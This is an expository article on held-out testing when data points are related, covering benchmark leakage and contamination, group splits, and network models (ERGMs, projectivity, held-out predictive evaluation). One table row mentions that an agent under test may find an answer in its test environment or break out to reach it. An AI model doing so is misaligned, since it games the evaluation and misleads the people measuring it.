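# Held-out tests for related data: from network models to leakage in AI benchmarks

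## Why a random hold-out can fail when data points are related

A held-out test estimates how well a predictive model will do on data not used to build it. The researcher sets aside some of the data, fits the model to the rest, and compares the model's predictions for the set-aside part with the true answers. Most published scores for machine-learning systems, from spam filters to large language models, come from such tests. The estimate is reliable only if the set-aside data resemble the future cases of interest, including in how closely they are related to the training data. Data points often share a patient, an author, a source text or a friend, so a random split will usually put points related to the set-aside ones in the training data.

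### Training data, test data and the i.i.d. assumption

A researcher fits the model to a training set and sets aside other examples as a test set. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper written at the competition platform Kaggle, gives the textbook account. In this account, each example pairs an input (such as an email) with a label ("spam" or "not spam"), and all examples come from one fixed distribution, meaning a source that yields some kinds of example more often than others. Training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that one draw carries no information about the next and that every draw comes from the same source.

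The assumption matters because a model fitted to data picks up correlations, whatever their cause. A spam filter may rely on a word in the subject line that has nothing to do with why a message is spam. If the test emails are i.i.d. draws from the same source, that correlation will be about as strong in them, and in next month's emails too if the source has not changed. The test score is then a fair estimate of future performance, even though nobody knows which correlations the filter relies on.

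A single split leaves part of the data unused for training, and the score depends somewhat on which examples are in the test set. Cross-validation reduces both problems. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k equal parts, fits the model k times, each time leaving out a different part and testing on it, and averages the results. With 500 examples and k = 5, every fit uses 400 examples and every example is tested once. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in choosing the test set, but it doesn't correct for relations between examples, because related examples can be in both the training and test sets in all five splits.

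### Leakage without a copy

Leakage is information that reaches a model during training or testing but would not be available in the situation the test should represent. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) notes that no formal definition is widely accepted. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe it as a spurious relationship between inputs and answers that arises from how the data were collected, sampled or processed. That relationship does not exist in the population the scientific claim is about, so the score is usually too high. Their survey found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields, and they regard that count as a lower bound.

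The simplest case is a duplicate record that appears in both the training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan list dependence between training and test samples as a separate type of leakage, which can occur without duplicates. In one of their examples, a study predicted gene mutations from images of tissue, and different images of the same patient appeared on both sides of the split. The claim was about new patients, but the test measured performance on patients whose tissue was already in the training data. Proteins present the same problem, because members of a protein family tend to resemble each other and a random split puts some on each side.

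Apicella and colleagues describe a study of Alzheimer's disease that used about 1,200 brain scans from 340 patients. The researchers first assigned scans to training and test data at random, then repeated the experiment with each patient's scans kept together. Accuracy dropped by about 8%. A model can use quirks of an individual brain, or artefacts of the recording, that recur across a patient's scans.

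Whether any of this counts as leakage depends on the claim being made, so it cannot be determined from the data alone. Kapoor and Narayanan make an explicit exception for claims about data with the same dependence structure as the test. A clinic that wants to read follow-up scans of its existing patients has good reason to test on existing patients, but the score from that split would mislead a clinic that expects new patients.

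In AI evaluation, the usual test set is a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks (its items) with a method for scoring the answers. Contamination is leakage in which benchmark material was in the training data. Language models are trained on text collections so large that the people who assemble them cannot be sure of their contents. According to Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, these collections may include the benchmark itself, the text it was built from, or text very similar to it. It therefore makes sense to count equivalent material as contamination too. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a semantic duplicate if it is worded differently from a test item but its solution is enough to solve that item.

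Keeping a benchmark secret helps less than one might hope. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by the remedies it survives:

| What reaches the model | Why a secret test set may not help |
|---|---|
| The item itself, in any form | Secrecy does work here, as long as it lasts |
| The source document behind the item | The document was public before anyone wrote the item |
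| The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | The training data postdate the event |
| The pattern that the item follows | In their words, "the item is new, but the template is not" |
| The answer, found during the test | An agent may find it in the test environment or break out to reach it |

The source document and the pattern matter most here, because a training text can share either with a test item without being a copy of it.

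Sculley and colleagues go further and argue that i.i.d. testing is the wrong ideal for generative AI, because people want to know how a system handles tasks unlike anything in its training. They propose imagining a small ring around every training example and excluding any test item that falls inside one. They leave open how to define similarity and how close is too close. Those are the hard parts of the proposal, and the answers will differ between a benchmark of arithmetic puzzles and one of legal questions.

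### A hundred templates

A random split usually puts related items in both the training set and the test set. Suppose a benchmark has 100 templates, each a question pattern with blanks for names and numbers, and each template yields five items. Items from the same template are siblings. A researcher randomly picks 100 of the 500 items as the test set and trains a model on the other 400.

Take any one test item. Each of its four siblings has a probability of about 0.2 of being in the test set too, so all four are there with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. The probability that at least one sibling is in the training data is therefore

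1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984, or about 99.8%.

(Accounting for the fixed size of the test set makes the figure very slightly higher.) On average, 3.2 of the four siblings are in the training data. A template is absent from the training data only if all five of its items land in the test set. A researcher would need about thirty such random splits to expect one case.

If the researcher instead picks 20 whole templates for testing, the sizes stay the same, with 400 items for training and 100 for testing, but no test item has a sibling in training. This is a group split, which keeps each set of related items entirely on one side. If a model solves 90% of items when it has trained on a sibling and 60% when it has not, it will score almost exactly 90% on the random split and about 60% on the group split. Both scores are valid, the first as an estimate of performance on new items from the same 100 templates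 and the second as an estimate of performance on templates that are not in the training data.

Real benchmarks come close to this arithmetic. In *WirelessMathBench-XL*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 4,027 problems from 836 research papers on wireless communication, just under five per paper, and put 800 of them in a test set without regard to source. Of those 800, 766 (about 96%) share a source paper with the training data. The other 34 come from 29 papers, so at least 24 of these papers supplied only one problem and had no others that could end up in the training data. Li and colleagues report the overlap and also release a group split of 3,222 training and 805 test problems with no paper in common. They caution that separating the papers controls overlap only within the benchmark's own files, since the papers themselves may still be in a model's pretraining data. The same limit applies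 to every benchmark for language models.

Siblings matter only if a model tends to succeed or fail on them together, and there is direct evidence that one model does. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) ran a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of grade-school maths problems from templates. Templates explained about three quarters of the variation in success between items. If the items were independent, the share would be near zero.

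Qiu's work also shows how easily a careful split can group by the wrong thing. The benchmark's 250 templates come from 100 original questions, each with templates at two or all three difficulty levels. Qiu first split the templates within each level, so no template appeared on both sides, but between 28 and 37 of the original questions did. Splitting by original question instead removed this overlap. The main estimates hardly changed, so such a leak does not always do harm, but Qiu could only learn that by redoing the analysis.

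The right unit to keep together depends on the material. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering calculations, keeps textbook chapters whole because items from one chapter share notation, structure and intermediate results. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models recover the layout of forms, assigns 49 templates to training, 10 to validation (the data for choosing between versions of a model) and 11 to testing, with 100 items in each template. With only 11 templates in the test set, a single template shifts a subject area's share by about nine percentage points, and in the worst case an area's share differs by more than 26 points between training and test data. A drop in score after a group split may therefore come partly from a changed mix of topics, as well as from the absence of related items in the training data.

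### From groups to networks

Templates are an easy case because each item belongs to exactly one template, but relations between items are often more complicated. A question may share its author with one item, its source document with another and its solution method with a third, and no division into separate groups preserves all three relations. A network, or graph, can describe such relations. Social scientists have long worked with friendship networks, in which everyone is potentially related to everyone else.

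The people in a friendship network are its nodes, and a friendship between two of them is a tie, or edge. Every pair of nodes has an edge variable, which equals 1 if the pair is tied and 0 if it is not. The absence of a tie is thus a piece of data as well. The adjacency matrix sets out all these values in a grid, as here for five invented people:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
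| **Ana** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chloe** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Dev** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Eva** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Friendship is mutual in this example, so each off-diagonal value appears twice. The diagonal is zero because nobody is tied to themselves. That leaves ten distinct edge variables, five of them equal to 1.

Ties in a social network are rarely independent. *Selection of Exponential-Family Random Graph Models via Held-Out Predictive Evaluation (HOPE)* (Yin, Phillips and Butts, 2019) analyses a real network of 50 teenage girls, in which 74 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 6%, were friends. Whenever one girl was friends with two others, those two were friends with each other 42% of the time. Some of this may come from shared circumstances rather than introductions by a mutual friend, but either way the visible ties help considerably in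 predicting a hidden one.

Suppose a researcher hides the value for Ben and Chloe and asks a model to predict it from the other nine. Six of those nine are for pairs that include Ben or Chloe, and they indicate how sociable each of them is. They also show that Ana is a friend of both, which makes a tie between Ben and Chloe more likely. The hidden value is therefore related to most of the visible ones, much like a test item that has related items in the training data.

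Suppose instead that the researcher hides the values for Ben with Ana, Chloe, Dev and Eva, leaving six values that don't involve him. A model can still use general regularities, such as how common ties are and how often they close into triangles, and any recorded facts about Ben, such as his age. But it has no direct evidence on whether Ben has any friends. It must now predict a newcomer's ties rather than fill a gap among known people. Yin and colleagues use both kinds of hold-out and warn that the results can differ, since each gives the model different information and a different task. In both, they hide only the values and keep the variables in the model, because deleting a variable would change the probability model.

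Even the newcomer's case does not fully separate training from test data, because the other person in each hidden pair remains visible. In research on predicting which proteins bind to each other, Park and Marcotte, whose work *SPRINT* summarises, divided test pairs by whether the training data contained both proteins, one or neither. Prediction methods did markedly better on pairs whose proteins were already in the training data. Nearly all earlier cross-validation sets consisted of pairs with both proteins present, so the published scores reflected performance on the easiest kind of pair. Such pairs made up only 19.2% of a large database of human protein pairs, while 49.2% had one protein in the training data and 31.6% had neither.

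Statisticians built exponential-family random graph models for networks whose ties depend on one another, and hold-outs for these models have their own literature. There is no established literature under that name on how much of the method carries over to AI benchmarks, where the nodes would be items and training documents. No published work appears to fit such a model to benchmark items to check for leakage. Any account of how the method carries over therefore has to be reconstructed from related work. It also has to allow for the fact that a model of a friendship network must predict the ties, whereas a model taking a benchmark must predict answers, and the ties between items matter for deciding what to hide.

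## How exponential-family random graph models make ties depend on each other

An exponential-family random graph model (ERGM) gives a probability to every possible network on a fixed set of nodes. The five people in the friendship example have ten edge variables, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks are possible. Choosing 1,024 probabilities one at a time would be impractical, so the researcher picks a few features to count, such as ties and triangles, and makes the probability of a network depend only on those counts. The choice of features determines whether the ties are independent of each other.

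### The formula

Krivitsky, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Random Graph Models (ERGMs) using statnet*, a tutorial by the developers of the statnet software, write the probability of a network y as

P(Y = y) = exp(θ₁g₁(y) + θ₂g₂(y) + … + θₚgₚ(y)) / k(θ).

Y is the uncertain network and y is one particular form it could take. Each g is a statistic computed from y, such as the number of ties or triangles. Each θ is a parameter, the weight on that statistic. If the triangle parameter is positive, a network with more triangles is more probable than one with the same number of ties but fewer triangles.

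The denominator k(θ), the normalising constant, is the sum of the numerator over all possible networks. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

The five friends have five ties and one triangle (Ana, Ben and Chloe). With an edge parameter of −2 and a triangle parameter of 1, the numerator is exp(−10 + 1), or about 0.0001. The network with no ties has a numerator of 1, so it is about 8,000 times as probable as this particular network. But there are 252 networks with five ties and only one with none.

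With five people, a computer can quickly add up the 1,024 terms of k(θ), one for each possible network. The 50 girls in Yin and colleagues' network have 1,225 edge variables, and the number of possible networks has 369 digits. *Highly scalable maximum likelihood and conjugate Bayesian inference for ERGMs* explains that averaging over networks drawn at random doesn't work either, because the terms vary too unevenly to give a stable estimate. Researchers usually fit these models with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates networks by changing a few ties at a time.

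### The probability of a single tie

The normalising constant drops out when the question is about one tie and the rest of the network is known. Take two people, i and j, and hold every other edge variable fixed. Only two networks are then possible, y⁺ with the tie and y⁻ without it. The ratio of their probabilities is

P(y⁺) / P(y⁻) = exp(θ₁δ₁ + θ₂δ₂ + … + θₚδₚ), where δ = g(y⁺) − g(y⁻).

Both probabilities have the same k(θ), so it cancels. Each δ is a change statistic, the amount by which a count rises when the tie is switched from absent to present. Since one of the two networks must be the real one, the ratio is the odds of the tie, and its logarithm is

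log-odds of the tie = θ₁δ₁ + θ₂δ₂ + … + θₚδₚ.

A log-odds of x corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Adding a tie always raises the number of ties by one. It raises the number of triangles by the number of friends the two people have in common. With parameters of −2 and 1, this gives:

| Triangles the tie would close | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0.27 |
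| 2 | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0.50 |

Ben and Eva have no friend in common, so their probability of being friends is 0.12. Ben and Chloe have Ana in common, so theirs is 0.27. If Ana and Dev became friends, Ana and Chloe would have both Ben and Dev in common, and their probability would rise from 0.27 to 0.50. Dependence between ties here means only that a change in one tie changes the probability of another.

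Krivitsky and colleagues fit the same kind of model to marriages among 16 families in Renaissance Florence, where 20 of the 120 possible pairs were linked. With ties as the only statistic, the edge parameter is −1.61, which gives each pair a tie probability of 0.167, exactly the share of pairs with a tie. Shalizi and Rinaldo (2011), in *Consistency under sampling of exponential random graph models*, derive the general rule that the best-fitting parameters are those at which the expected value of each statistic equals its observed value. When Krivitsky and colleagues add triangles, the edge parameter becomes −1.69 and the triangle parameter is 0.19. The probability of a tie is then 0.16 if it would close no triangles, 0.18 if it would close one and 0.21 if it would close two. The network has only three triangles, and the triangle parameter is less than a third of its standard error, so these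 marriages give no real evidence of clustering.

### Independent ties and dependent ties

In some ERGMs the change statistic for a pair does not depend on the other ties. Krivitsky and colleagues fit one in which the log-odds of a marriage between two families depend on their combined wealth. The probability of a marriage is about 0.08 if each family has a wealth of 10, in the data's units, and about 0.18 if each has 50. Marriages involving any third family do not affect these probabilities. Wealth is a covariate, a recorded fact about the nodes, and ties in such a model are independent given the covariates. The probability of the whole network is then the product of the probabilities for the separate pairs, which makes it much simpler to fit the model and to split the data.

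A model of this kind can still allow for some people being more sociable than others. *Exponential-Family Models of Random Graphs* (Schweinberger, Krivitsky and colleagues, 2017) describes several models, including the β-model, in which each node has its own parameter and the log-odds of a tie are the sum of the two nodes' parameters. Other ties help the researcher estimate those parameters, but once the parameters are known, the other ties add nothing to the prediction of a given tie.

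Independent ties can also produce many triangles. Suppose pupils mostly befriend others in their own year, and the data don't record the year. If Ana and Ben are both friends with Chloe, they are probably all in the same year, which makes a tie between Ana and Ben more likely. Chloe introducing them to each other would produce the same pattern. Shalizi and Rinaldo note that researchers who include both similarity and a clustering term often find a clustering effect beyond similarity. That is a reason to include the clustering term, though unrecorded similarity could still account for part of the effect.

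With a triangle statistic in the model, the researcher can no longer break the network into separate observations. Each set of three people has three edge variables and eight possible configurations, but these sets are not separate data points. Two sets with two people in common also share an edge variable, so the state of one limits the possible states of the other. *The analysis of social network data* concludes that the proper unit of analysis in such a model is in general the whole network, so a friendship network of 50 girls counts as a single observation.

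### Why researchers rarely count triangles directly

The plain triangle count has a serious defect in larger networks, where it can put almost all the probability on the network in which everyone is friends with everyone. With 50 people and the same parameters as in the example above, −2 and 1, this complete network has 1,225 ties and 19,600 triangles, so its numerator is exp(−2,450 + 19,600), or exp(17,150). Removing ties raises the edge term in the exponent but lowers the triangle term by much more, so the complete network has a probability above 99.8%. Among five people, the complete network has ten ties and ten triangles, a numerator of exp(−10), and almost no chance of occurring.

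Statisticians call a model near-degenerate when it puts nearly all the probability on a few extreme networks, usually almost empty or almost complete ones. According to Schweinberger and colleagues, the problem went unnoticed at first because early researchers fitted ERGMs with pseudo-likelihood, an approximate method that masked it. Later researchers simulated networks from the fitted models and sometimes got almost every possible tie, although the observed network had only a moderate number. Better estimation fixed some of these cases, but in others the model itself was at fault. Degeneracy therefore limits which models a researcher can usefully fit, although a specification that fails for large networks may work well for a family or a classroom.

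The trouble comes from giving every triangle the same weight. A tenth friend in common raises the log-odds of a tie as much as the first did, so triangles breed more triangles. One remedy is to confine the dependence to known blocks, such as school classes. The usual one is to replace the triangle count with geometrically weighted edgewise shared partners (GWESP). A shared partner of two tied people is a third person tied to both, and the statistic gives each further shared partner less weight than the one before. Its formula is

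GWESP = e^τ × Σₘ [1 − (1 − e^−τ)^m] × pₘ,

where pₘ is the number of tied pairs with exactly m shared partners, the sum runs from m = 1 to n − 2 for a network of n nodes, and τ (the decay parameter) sets how quickly the weights fall. A tied pair's first shared partner adds 1 to the statistic, and its m-th adds (1 − e^−τ)^(m−1). At τ = 0.25 the first three shared partners add 1, 0.22 and 0.05. At τ = 0.75, the value that *Neural posterior estimation on exponential random graph models* adopts for networks of 90 nodes, they add 1, 0.53 and 0.28.

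The change statistic also has to include a new tie's effect on the pairs around it. Ready and Power work through the cases at τ = 0.25 in *ERGM predictions and GWESP*. If a tie closes one triangle and neither existing side had a shared partner before, all three sides now have one, and the statistic rises by 3. If one existing side already had a shared partner, it gains a second, and the statistic rises by only 2.22. A tie that closes two triangles whose existing sides had no shared partners raises the statistic by 5.22.

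Ready and Power apply published estimates from a study of American school friendships, in which the GWESP parameter was 1.726. For two Asian boys in the eighth grade, the probability of friendship is 0.02 if the tie closes no triangle, 0.78 if it closes one and 0.99 if it closes two. They warn that the last two figures assume the triangles' other sides had no shared partners before, which is uncommon in real networks. They suggest also showing the result for a rise of 1 in the GWESP statistic, which is roughly what happens when a tie closes one triangle whose other two sides already have several shared partners. The probability for the two boys is then about 0.10.

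### What changes when a researcher deletes a node

The smallest possible example shows why Yin and colleagues hide values instead of deleting variables. In it, the edge parameter is −1 and the triangle parameter is 2.

Suppose first that Ana and Ben are the only people in the network. There is one edge variable, and no triangle can form. The numerators are 1 without the tie and e⁻¹ = 0.3679 with it, so the probability of a tie is

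0.3679 / (1 + 0.3679) = 0.269.

Now add Chloe and keep the parameters as they are. There are three edge variables and eight possible networks:

| Ties in the network | Number of such networks | Numerator of each | Networks in which Ana and Ben are tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | e⁻¹ = 0.3679 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | e⁻² = 0.1353 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | e⁻³⁺² = 0.3679 | 1 |

The normalising constant is 1 + 3 × 0.3679 + 3 × 0.1353 + 0.3679 = 2.8775. The four networks in which Ana and Ben are tied have numerators adding up to 0.3679 + 2 × 0.1353 + 0.3679 = 1.0064. With nothing known about Chloe's ties, the probability that Ana and Ben are tied is therefore

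1.0064 / 2.8775 = 0.350.

Change statistics give the same answer. Chloe is friends with both Ana and Ben with probability 0.175. If she is, a tie between Ana and Ben would close a triangle, so its log-odds are −1 + 2 = 1 and its probability is 0.731. If she isn't, the tie can't close a triangle and its probability is 0.269. The average, weighted by the probability of each case, is 0.350. Deleting Chloe gives 0.269, which is correct if we know she isn't friends with both, but not when her friendships are unknown.

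The error also affects the parameter estimates. Suppose a researcher takes many three-person networks of this kind, deletes the third person from each, and fits the two-person model to the remaining pairs. Ties would be present in 35% of those pairs, so the edge parameter would be estimated at about −0.62 instead of −1, and the triangle parameter could not be estimated. If the triangle parameter is zero, the two- and three-person calculations both give a tie probability of 0.269, and the deletion causes no such error.

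*Outliers and Influential Observations in Exponential Random Graph Models* (2018), which measures how strongly each person affects a fitted model, therefore distinguishes deleting a node from treating its edge variables as unobserved. The second operation requires a way to estimate parameters when some values are hidden, which the next section covers.

### The dispute over projectivity

Shalizi and Rinaldo asked which ERGMs avoid this problem. They call a model projective if the same parameters hold for a network and for every part of it. Formally, summing the large network's distribution over all the edge variables outside a chosen set of nodes must give the model for that set, with the same parameters. The example with Chloe fails because the sum gives 0.350 and the smaller model gives 0.269.

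Their main theorem states that an ERGM is projective if and only if its statistics have separable increments. Adding nodes to a network raises the statistics by some amount. The increments are separable if the possible amounts, and the number of ways of obtaining each, are the same whatever the existing network looks like. Adding Chloe to Ana and Ben makes a simple check:

| Chloe's friends | Added if Ana and Ben are not tied | Added if they are tied |
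|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 ties, 0 triangles | 0 ties, 0 triangles |
| Ana only | 1 tie, 0 triangles | 1 tie, 0 triangles |
| Ben only | 1 tie, 0 triangles | 1 tie, 0 triangles |
| Both | 2 ties, 0 triangles | 2 ties, 1 triangle |

The added ties are the same in both columns but the added triangles differ, so a model with a triangle term is not projective. The same argument applies to any count of a pattern involving more than two nodes. Models whose ties are independent given covariates are projective if their parameters stay fixed as the network grows, but Shalizi and Rinaldo consider them "sociologically extremely implausible".

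The theorem undermines the common practice of fitting an ERGM to part of a network and applying the parameters to the whole. In *Projection as a Defense Mechanism for Social Network Models* (2011), a blog post about the paper, Shalizi imagines a researcher who observes friendships among 500 of a school's 2,000 students, fits an ERGM to the 500 as if they were the whole school, and treats the parameters as facts about all 2,000. Unless the model is projective, the parameters for the 500 need not have any usable relation to those for the 2,000.

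Schweinberger, Krivitsky and Butts (2017), in *A note on the role of projectivity in likelihood-based inference*, replied that this is the wrong calculation. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the model for the whole population. For the 500 students, it is the sum of the probabilities of all 2,000-student networks that agree with the observed part. That sum is correct whether or not the model is projective, as long as the way the researcher came to observe those students doesn't distort the result, for instance by depending on unobserved friendships. In the small example, it is the sum over Chloe's ties that gave 0.350.

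Schweinberger and colleagues also argue that a model need not be projective for its estimates to converge on the truth as networks grow, though they say other readers of the theorem have concluded that it must be. Their counterexample is a model with independent ties that become less likely as the network grows. If people have two friends on average, the chance that a given pair are friends is about 4% among 50 people and 0.1% among 2,000. This model is not projective, yet its estimates converge. Because its ties are independent, the example doesn't show what happens with clustering, but they report that convergence results also exist for models with GWESP terms.

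They also question whether projectivity is desirable. It would require three people picked from a party of thirty to interact as they would if they were the only three there.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Shalizi and Rinaldo write that a researcher who postulates an ERGM for the whole network must treat the unobserved part as missing data. In his post, Shalizi describes the sum over all compatible networks as correct but "toilsome and infeasible". For the school, it would involve 1,874,250 unobserved edge variables. Schweinberger and colleagues answer that simulation can approximate the sum when the population is small, as in their networks of 56 brain regions, or when it divides into blocks. Shalizi adds that a researcher who doesn't know the size of the whole network probably can't use this approach.

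A held-out test avoids most of these difficulties because the researcher has the whole network, knows how many nodes it has, and chooses how many and which values to hide.

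## Hiding ties and nodes without removing them

Held-out predictive evaluation (HOPE) tests an ERGM by hiding some values in a complete network and checking how well the model predicts them. Every edge variable stays in the model, even when its value is hidden, so the predictions come from a model of the whole network.

### The procedure

Yin and colleagues apply HOPE to a network that the sociologist Emmanuel Lazega recorded among the 36 partners of a New England law firm. Two partners are tied if both reported working with the other. There are 630 possible pairs, and 115 of them are tied. One version of the test goes like this:

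1. The researcher divides the 630 edge variables at random into 18 batches of 35.
2. The values in the first batch become missing.
3. The researcher fits the ERGM to the 595 visible values, using a likelihood that adds up over every way of filling the gaps.
4. With the fitted parameters, a computer simulates 500 networks. The visible values are the same in all of them, and only the 35 hidden values vary. If a pair is tied in 150 of the 500, its predicted probability is 0.3.
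5. The researcher scores the predictions against the true values.
6. The first batch becomes visible again, the second becomes missing, and the process repeats until all 18 batches have had a turn.

The batches can also be smaller or less random. Single-pair hold-out hides one value at a time and takes 630 fits. It needs no simulation, because the change statistics give the exact probability of one tie when the rest of the network is known. Node hold-out hides the 35 values that involve one lawyer and takes 36 fits. Fitting takes most of the computing time, but the fits are independent and can run in parallel.

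Yin and colleagues suggest random batches as the general default, with each batch containing as many values as node hold-out would hide (n − 1 in a network of n people with mutual ties). Their notation can mislead anyone trying to reproduce this, because M is the number of batches in the formulas but the number of values per batch in the case studies, which use 18 batches with M = 35.

### Missing friendships in 14 schools

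HOPE began as a way to check guesses about missing data. Wang, Butts and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple imputation for missing edge data*, used ERGMs to fill in unrecorded friendships in 14 schools from Add Health, a large US study of adolescents. Researchers can't check those guesses against the survey, so they hide friendships that it did record, fill them in by the same method and count the mistakes.

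Wang and colleagues concluded that the method was viable if researchers accounted for the study's design, which left values missing for several reasons. Those reasons also matter for the test, which supports the method only if the hidden values resemble the missing ones. When a pupil never returned the questionnaire, all of that pupil's answers are missing, so hiding a whole node resembles the gap more closely than hiding a few scattered pairs.

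Three years later Yin and colleagues, again including Butts, used the check to choose between models. The work on schools had aimed to fill in missing values, but here the filled-in values were used to judge which model had learned something about the network.

### Adding up over the hidden values

The fitting step needs a likelihood for a network with gaps. Handcock and Gile (2010), in *Modeling social networks from sampled data*, use the sum that came up in the dispute over projectivity:

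L(θ) = Σ P(Y = visible values combined with v),

where v runs over every possible set of hidden values. With 35 hidden values there are 2³⁵ sets, or about 34 billion. For an ERGM, the sum simplifies to a ratio of two normalising constants:

L(θ) = k(θ | visible values) / k(θ).

The denominator adds up the numerators of all possible networks, as before. The top line adds up only the numerators of networks that agree with the visible values. Handcock and Gile estimate the ratio with two simulations, one that can change any tie and one that can change only the hidden ties. They describe this as only slightly harder than fitting the complete network.

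In a fully observed network, the best-fitting parameters make the expected counts equal the observed ones. A network with gaps has no observed count of triangles, so the expected count given the visible values takes its place.

All this assumes that the choice of what to hide doesn't depend on the hidden values, once the visible ones are taken into account. Statisticians call such data missing at random. A survey may not meet this condition, but a researcher who hides pairs at random, or one person at a time, meets it by design. Hiding only real ties would violate the condition. If the researcher hid 35 of the lawyers' 115 ties and no pairs without ties, the visible data would have 80 ties among 595 pairs, a density of 13% instead of 18%, and the fitted model would predict too few ties everywhere.

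There is good evidence that the method works on this network. Handcock and Gile simulated a survey that follows contacts among the same 36 lawyers. The survey starts with two partners, records all their ties, then moves on to everyone they work with, and then to everyone those people work with. They ran it from all 630 possible starting pairs and fitted a model with clustering and covariates to each result.

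On average, the estimates were within 1% of those from the full data. The typical error ranged from 1.2% of the full-data value for the edge parameter to 5.3% for one of the covariates. These figures exclude one starting pair, two partners who worked with nobody, because that survey stopped at once with 69 visible values, none of them a tie. Some of the other small samples also gave poor estimates, and samples of equal size could differ a lot in how much they revealed.

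### Hiding, deleting and entering a zero

Ordinary cross-validation would leave out a node by removing one person from the 36-person firm and fitting the model to the other 35. Unless the model is projective, its parameters then mean something different from what they mean for the whole firm, as in the example with Chloe. Deleting a scattered pair is even odder, because a triangle with one side deleted can't be counted as present or absent.

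A researcher could get round this by entering a zero for the hidden pair, but that would record the two people as not tied. Network researchers do sometimes remove the test ties from a graph and fit models to what is left. *Graphon-Level Bayesian Predictive Synthesis for Random Network* (2025) selects 10% of the nodes for testing and hides each of their ties with probability one half, so these nodes are "present but half observed". It then fits several models to the graph without the hidden ties and combines their predictions, using weights fitted on a second hidden set. If the model were an ERGM, the missing ties would distort the fit in the way just described, and the fitted model would also treat the half-observed people as unsociable.

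When ties are independent, hiding whether a pair is tied gives the same estimates as deleting the pair, because the probability of the whole network is a product with one factor for each pair. If the pair has a tie with probability p, summing over the hidden value gives p + (1 − p) = 1, so the pair drops out of the likelihood. The equivalence fails in a model with a triangle term, because the hidden value also appears in the factors for other ties and the sum can't be separated from them.

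Much of the work on network cross-validation concerns simpler models. *Penalized Network Cross-Validation for Nested Models by Edge-Sampling* (2025) assigns each pair of nodes to the training set with a fixed probability and to the evaluation set otherwise. In its models, every node has an unobserved position and ties are independent once the positions are known, so the split needs no special likelihood for dependent ties. The method penalizes larger models because cross-validation alone rejects models that are too simple but may accept ones that are too complicated. HOPE has no such penalty, though one might have helped in the lawyers example.

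### One pair or a whole person

The example of the five friends from earlier shows what we lose by holding out a node. Ben is friends with Ana and Chloe, and the other ties are Ana–Chloe, Chloe–Dev and Dev–Eva. To see the effect of hiding alone, we leave the edge parameter at −2 and the triangle parameter at 1 instead of refitting them.

If only the value for Ben and Chloe is hidden, their common friend Ana makes the probability of a tie 0.27, as before. If all four of Ben's values are hidden, there are 16 possible sets of friends for him. Give the set with no friends a weight of 1. A single friend then has a weight of e⁻² = 0.135, two friends who know each other e⁻⁴⁺¹ = 0.050, and two who don't e⁻⁴ = 0.018. The 16 weights add up to 1.80, and those of the sets that include Chloe add up to 0.303, so the probability that Ben and Chloe are friends is 0.303 / 1.80 = 0.17. The same calculation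 for the others gives:

| Ben with | Really friends? | Probability if only this value is hidden | Probability if all of Ben's values are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Chloe | Yes | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Dev | No | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Eva | No | 0.12 | 0.14 |

With one value hidden, the model can separate Eva from the others, though it is wrong about Dev. With all four hidden, it gives everyone nearly the same probability. Chloe's and Dev's are slightly higher because each has two friends among the remaining people, so a tie to either could be part of more triangles. Eva's probability rises because the model can no longer use the fact that she doesn't know Ben's friends.

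A random batch takes away much less information, even when it hides the same number of values. Suppose two lawyers both work with a third. The model can use that fact only if both ties to the third lawyer are visible. In a random batch of 35, both are visible about 89% of the time. In a node hold-out, one of the two lawyers is the hidden person, so both ties are never visible. When the batch sizes match, any difference in score comes from where the hidden values lie, not from how many there are.

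### The lawyers and the teenagers

Yin and colleagues compare five models on each of two networks, one of 36 lawyers and the earlier one of 50 teenage girls with 74 friendships. The simplest model has only an edge parameter and gives every pair the same probability of a tie. The clustering model adds a GWESP term and, for the teenagers, a term for how friendships are spread between popular and less popular girls. The covariate model instead uses the lawyers' seniority, practice (litigation or corporate), gender and office, and the teenagers' cannabis use. The fourth model has both clustering and covariate terms, and the fifth has extra covariate terms.

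One of their scores is accuracy on true ties, the share of simulated values that are correct for pairs that are actually tied. It amounts to the average probability the model gives to a real tie. A model that uses only the density should score about 0.18 for the lawyers and 0.06 for the teenagers.

| Network and model | Single pair hidden | Random batch hidden | Whole node hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
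| Lawyers, edges only | 0.192 | 0.180 | 0.179 |
| Lawyers, clustering | 0.388 | 0.370 | 0.215 |
| Lawyers, covariates | 0.306 | 0.307 | 0.300 |
| Lawyers, both | 0.430 | 0.419 | 0.337 |
| Teenagers, edges only | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| Teenagers, clustering | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.076 |
| Teenagers, covariates | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.081 |
| Teenagers, both | 0.483 | 0.463 | 0.101 |

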